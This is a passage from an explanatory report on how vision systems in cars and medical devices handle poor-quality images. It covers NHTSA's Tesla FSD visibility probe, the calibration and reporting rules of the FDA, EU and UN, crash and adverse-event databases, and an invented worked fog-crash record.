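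Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches situations that cameras miss. Electrek is guessing from the document's title and acknowledges that it does not know the contents. The article also quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He maintained that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal. Electrek disputes his claim that no high-resolution radar existed at the time.

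Musk's second point has some basis. Ordinary vehicle radar gives a coarse picture, and bridges, signs and parked cars all return echoes. Software that braked for every stationary echo would brake constantly, so developers often program it to discount such echoes, and it may discount a stopped car as well. When radar and cameras disagree, the software also has to select which to use, and it can do that well only if each sensor's uncertainty report remains reliable in poor conditions.

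An earlier Tesla investigation suggests that adding radar does not fully solve the problem. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Tesla had only started dropping radar around the middle of that year, so most of the cars in those crashes probably still used it. If so, they hit vehicles at the scene despite having both cameras and radar. Lidar has weaknesses too. In the tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues described earlier, simulated snow, missing beams and other faults made a lidar detector's confidence much less reliable.

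The nine FSD crashes cannot settle the question, because they include no comparable cars with radar. Tesla may have better evidence, and NHTSA has asked it for any reduced-visibility tests from before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions. Recordings from cars with both cameras and radar would be especially useful, because engineers could check whether the radar detected the vehicles that the cameras missed.

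### What happened after the Autopilot investigation

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. According to Digital Trends, the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. A software update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

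The recall dealt with the driver's behaviour, so it did not establish whether flashing lights or darkness had impaired the sensors. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, after its preliminary analysis had found crashes in cars that already had it. Installing an update therefore does not guarantee that the problem is fixed. The same caution applies to the visibility update, which Tesla judged by looking back at nine crashes. A better test would follow cars with and without the update through the same kinds of fog and glare and compare how early each alerted the driver.

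Drivers may also get no warning when visibility is good. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles after reports that FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. By December it was examining 62 complaints. Ott writes that, according to regulators, many of the drivers in accidents said their cars had behaved erratically without warning. A detector that responded only to glare or fog might not have helped these drivers, because the software may have made the wrong decision even when the cameras had a clear view.

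A more recent crash shows why the driver cannot always serve as the fallback. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part. However early an alert came, it could not have helped a sleeping driver unless it woke him.

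### Where the visibility investigation stands

NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer the July request. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to 23 September. Those eight include the list of alerts and their confidence thresholds, the measures to reduce false alarms, details of the crashes, and the material on radar. The answers on alert timing, the change from red to yellow and the detectors' error counts were still due in August.

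A Digital Trends chronology published after the Fairfield crash lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility investigation. It lists no recall and no closing of the investigation.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA may not become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, arguing that disclosure would help competitors and expose personal information. *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response, so NHTSA has no public version. Outside researchers therefore cannot check Tesla's estimate that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, or compare its alert times with the distances drivers need.

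## What must developers report before release and after a failure?

Most rules for imaging systems require developers to describe the conditions in which a system works, but few require evidence that its confidence is right when the image is poor. After a failure, the main public databases in the United States rarely show how good the image was, how confident the system was or when it warned anyone.

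### Duties before release

| Rule | Calibrated figure | Stated operating range | Check on input quality | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Describe any calibration | Yes | Describe any checks | No |
| FDA rule for retinal diagnostic software | No | Warnings about image quality | User training and instructions | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | No | Yes | Input specifications, when appropriate | Yes, but not yet in force for high-risk systems |
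| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | No | Yes, with a minimum detection range | Yes | Yes, where a country applies it |
| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, where a country applies it |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | No set figure | Yes | If the safety analysis calls for one | No |
| EASA guidance (aviation) | Monitor output confidence | Yes | Yes | No |

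None of these rules sets a maximum calibration error, and a single limit could do little good. The system in the example in the first section would pass a limit of 0.05 on its mostly clean test images, even though it was far too confident on blurred ones. A useful rule would have to name the conditions, such as blur or a new scanner, and require developers to report calibration error separately for each.

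### Medical devices

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that applicants describe the model's inputs, any quality checks on them and any calibration of the output. It also recommends that they report performance for relevant subgroups, which can include different scanners. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the guidance says developers should also monitor products after release for problems such as drift.

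The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority of two lists of documents the agency planned to publish that year. The final version would still only make recommendations, because FDA guidance does not bind companies.

Companies must pass a review before they can sell most of these products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them by a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to a product already on the market. But if nobody tested the earlier product on blurred images, equivalence to it is no evidence of how the new one handles them.

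Some binding FDA rules mention image quality. The regulation for retinal diagnostic software, written when the agency authorised IDx-DR in 2018, requires manufacturers to teach users how to take good photographs and to warn them about factors that affect image quality. The rule for radiology triage software requires labels to describe situations in which the software may fail, and gives poor image quality as an example. A manufacturer can satisfy both rules without reporting how much confidence or accuracy falls on poor images.

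Another FDA mechanism, the predetermined change control plan, could help with scanner upgrades. The plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan could cover new decision thresholds after an upgrade like the one in Scotland and specify how many local cases are needed to set and check them.

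Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Article 13 requires instructions that state the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A manufacturer that knew or could have foreseen that fog or motion blur reduces accuracy would therefore have to disclose this, but neither article mentions calibration.

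These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment systems. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including most diagnostic imaging software.

The Act as passed in 2024 applies Articles 13 and 15 directly to such medical devices, but not to vehicles or aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the same requirements into account when it writes future vehicle and aviation rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way, so the two articles would no longer apply to them directly. Existing medical device law already requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy.

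### Cars and aircraft

UN Regulation 157 comes closest to a binding rule on degraded images. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads but the driver must be ready to take over. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect objects, which must be at least 46 metres at 60 km/h. The system must also detect conditions that shorten this range and respond, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

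At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. A 46-metre range leaves another 23 metres, or 1.4 seconds, for the system to react. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would need 65 metres in total, so this range is enough only if the car brakes automatically.

Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk. At a steady 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in that time, over three times its minimum detection range. The car therefore has to keep driving safely, and slow down if necessary, even after it detects that its view is getting worse.

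Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed under constant driver supervision, the same level of automation as Tesla's FSD. The manufacturer must describe the system's limits, how the system detects them, and how it informs the driver. Unlike Regulation 157, Regulation 171 sets no minimum detection range, because the driver is supposed to watch the road. As the last section explained, relying on the driver works poorly when the driver can see well and doesn't know that the cameras' view is poor.

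The United States does not apply these UN regulations, and car makers there certify their own vehicles. NHTSA is planning tests of how automated vehicles behave, which an entry on the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes as "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that officials hope to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The agenda entry covers only automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, so it would not cover FSD in its current supervised form.

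Two voluntary standards deal more directly with the causes of failure. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as glare from a low sun obscuring the view of a camera that works as designed. Developers look for conditions that could trigger unsafe behaviour, estimate the risk, change the design, and test for hazards they had not foreseen. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of analysis to AI components and their data. Both leave the developer to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and to justify that decision.

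The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest on monitoring. In its 2024 guidance, EASA says that a system should check whether its inputs, individually and as a distribution, fall within the range for which the developer has established the system's performance. The system should also check its output confidence and tell the user when either check fails. These are guidance objectives. A badly calibrated output can still pass a confidence check. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

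### What researchers are supposed to report

Hospitals and regulators rely partly on published studies, whose authors can follow reporting guidelines. The relevant items in those guidelines concern images that were missing or too poor to use.

| Guideline | Type of study | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | How they assessed and handled poor-quality or unavailable input data |
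| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with real patients | How they handled missing or low-quality data, and any significant errors and their apparent causes |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | How they handled indeterminate results and missing data |

These items matter because how researchers count ungradable patients can change a system's reported sensitivity, as in the earlier eye-clinic example. Readers can recalculate the figure if a paper includes these items. None of the items in the table requires a calibration result. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of prediction models, lists calibration among the performance measures to report but does not require a separate result for degraded images.

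Reporting has been poor on the item most relevant here. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana et al., 2022) examined 41 trials. Reports of 38 trials (93%) did not explain how poor-quality or unavailable inputs were assessed, and the same number lacked an analysis of performance errors. Some of the trials appeared before CONSORT-AI, so the audit is stronger evidence of gaps in reporting than of failure to follow the guideline.

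A later audit by Martindale and colleagues (2024) was more favourable. The 65 trials it covered reported a median of 90% of the applicable CONSORT-AI items, although only ten reported using the guideline. A trial report can still score highly on the whole checklist while omitting information about poor images. Only three of the 52 journals that published these trials explicitly endorsed or required the guideline.

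### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and if the crash meets one of the conditions listed in the order.

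| | Driver assistance, such as FSD | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Air bag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Certain crashes with only property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

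The five-day reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash, even if nobody has verified the claim. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The 2026 revision kept the 2025 requirements unchanged after NHTSA considered 14 public comments. The order needed fresh approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and NHTSA requested another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency is also planning to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could change what companies have to report.

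The public crash files have important gaps. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that manufacturers with limited data links may never learn of some crashes, while those with better links may report more crashes only because they learn of more. The files contain no mileage, so nobody can use them alone to compare companies' crash rates. They give the month of each crash but not the day, so readers cannot check whether weather stations recorded fog.

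Companies can ask to withhold the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), and the written description of the crash. These are the fields most likely to help someone investigating a degraded image. The version could identify which degradation detector was in use, and the written description is the only place for details that have no field of their own.

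Even if a company discloses whether a crash happened within the system's design domain, the answer may not help much. A company that defines the domain broadly enough to include fog can truthfully answer "yes" for a crash in which fog blocked the cameras' view.

### Adverse-event reports for medical devices

The FDA's public database of device failures has long been known as MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would likely cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

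Three studies show how little these reports contain about AI.

- Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data entering the device were the largest contributor. Mistakes in how people used the devices made up only about 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely to involve harm as device problems.
- Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 to be potentially related to AI, but another 148 (34.5%) did not contain enough information to tell.
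- Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports linked to 823 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices.

The last result does not show that the remaining devices were safe. The owner of a blood-glucose meter may recognise a wrong reading immediately, but when a missed cancer is finally discovered, the doctor may blame the disease or the human reader rather than the device.

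MAUDE is also poorly suited to failures that show up only across many cases. After the Scottish mammography upgrade, each extra flag looked like an ordinary false alarm, so nobody reading the cases one by one would have found the cause. An adverse-event system could accept reports of such trends, but the standard report describes a single event.

### Could a reader reconstruct the failure?

To find out why a warning came too late or not at all, a reader needs at least the image quality, the system's confidence and the time of any alert. The table compares typical entries in the two US databases with the data that UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to record.

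| Record | Image quality | Confidence | Time of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public US crash entry | General conditions at most | Written description only | Written description only |
| MAUDE report | Written description only | Written description only | Written description only |
| Regulation 157 recorder | No | No | Yes, accurate to about 1 second |

A typical entry in either US database therefore fails the test unless its author chose to include these details, and in the crash files the company may have withheld the description. A list of weather conditions that included fog would help, but it would not show what the camera recorded. Glare is even harder to identify from such a list, because it can occur in clear weather.

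The Regulation 157 recorder stores the time of each request for the driver to take over and a general reason for it, such as a system failure or an unplanned event, so a better record is technically possible. But if two recorded times are each off by one second, the interval between them can be off by up to two seconds, which is most of the 2.5 seconds that a driver may need to react.

Crash reports under the order lack details about visibility alerts. Tesla had already reported crashes under the order, but during its investigation NHTSA had to ask the company separately for the number and type of alerts before each crash and the time from the last alert to the crash.

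### How much should companies disclose?

NHTSA argues for short reports because it uses them to decide quickly which crashes to investigate. It does not intend them for comparing companies. Verifying each report first would delay those decisions, and NHTSA can demand mileage, video or sensor records once it opens an investigation. It also argues that requiring companies to report near misses and more detailed operating conditions would add to their work.

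Reporting already takes companies considerable time. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year, at about two hours each, for a total of 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous approval. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the car industry, questioned the estimates. It also asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes, but NHTSA refused.

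There are also good reasons to keep some information confidential. Camera recordings can show faces, number plates and a driver's home. Publishing exact thresholds and internal test results can help competitors. Engineers may also write less frankly about a fault if they expect their words to appear in court or in the news. US law prevents NHTSA from releasing personal information or valid trade secrets, even to state governments.

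Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue that the current reporting system leaves too much undisclosed. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), they describe Tesla as the only reporting company that regularly redacts crash details. They want companies to report mileage, fleet size, operating conditions and non-crash incidents such as unplanned stops. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* also calls mandatory incident reporting essential.

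The senators' letter raises the problem that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to the manufacturer, so the worst failures may leave the least evidence. More reporting fields alone would not solve this, but protected storage in the car would help if investigators could read it afterwards.

Better mileage data would improve comparisons between companies but would not explain why a warning came late. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), a bill he introduced in January 2026 would require companies to report mileage, unplanned stops and injuries. The release does not mention image quality, confidence or alert times.

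A few extra fields could fill much of this gap with a modest amount of extra work. If we assume they take 15 minutes per report and apply only to the 3,704 initial driver-assistance reports that NHTSA expects each year, they would add 926 hours a year. That is about 5% of the total reporting burden, or an average of 22 hours for each of the 43 companies that NHTSA expects to file these reports. A company that stores no alert times would have to redesign its recorder or answer "unknown".

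Companies could publish the time and type of each alert while regulators kept the video and thresholds confidential. An alert's time reveals little about how the software works, since the driver could have timed it. Investigators would still need the video and thresholds to find the cause of a failure.

### A worked failure record

This invented record describes a car with driver assistance that hits a stopped van in fog. The last column shows how much would appear in the public US crash files.

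| Field | Entry in the full record | Public US crash entry |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Make, model and year | Yes |
| Software | Driving software 8.2, fog detector 3.1 | Company may withhold the version |
| Date and time | 14 November, 07:42:16.0 | Month and year |
| System status | Engaged for the previous 14 minutes | Engaged |
| Image quality | Visibility of 80 metres, estimated afterwards from saved video | General conditions at most |
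| Fog detector | Score of 0.45 on entering the fog; alert threshold 0.60 | No field |
| Confidence in the van | None until 1.0 second before impact, then 0.41 | No field |
| Alert | Yellow message, no sound, 1.5 seconds before impact | No field |
| Driver | Looking ahead; did not brake before impact | Only if described |
| Outcome | Struck the van at 108 km/h; one person taken to hospital | Injury and object struck |
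| Missing evidence | Left-hand camera stopped 0.3 seconds before impact | Only if described |

All times have to come from the same clock, accurate to about a tenth of a second. The record should also separate what the car measured during the drive from what investigators worked out later. Here, an investigator used landmarks in the video to estimate visibility at 80 metres, an estimate the car never made.

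The car travelled at a steady 30 metres per second, so the times also give its distance from the van.

| Time before impact | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 s | 360 m | Car enters the fog |
| 3.0 s | 90 m | Fog score passes the alert threshold |
| 2.7 s | 80 m | Van comes into view |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | Message appears |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | System detects the van |
| 0 s | 0 m | Impact |

The detector took nine seconds to recognise the fog, and the software took another 1.5 seconds to display the message. An investigator can use these intervals to test possible repairs, assuming, as in the last section, that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to start braking and the car then slows at 6 m/s².

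| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Message appears as soon as the score passes the threshold | Driver brakes 15 m from the van and hits it at about 97 km/h |
| Car brakes automatically as soon as it detects the van | Car hits the van at about 84 km/h |
| Detector recognises the fog within 1 second and alerts the driver at once | Driver can brake 255 m from the van and needs 75 m to stop |

The slow detector was therefore the main problem, and a faster message or automatic braking at 0.41 confidence would not have prevented the crash. Lowering the alert threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 would have triggered a warning as the car entered the fog. One crash record cannot show how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause, so the manufacturer would need to count how often the score passes 0.40 on clear roads before judging whether the change is sensible.
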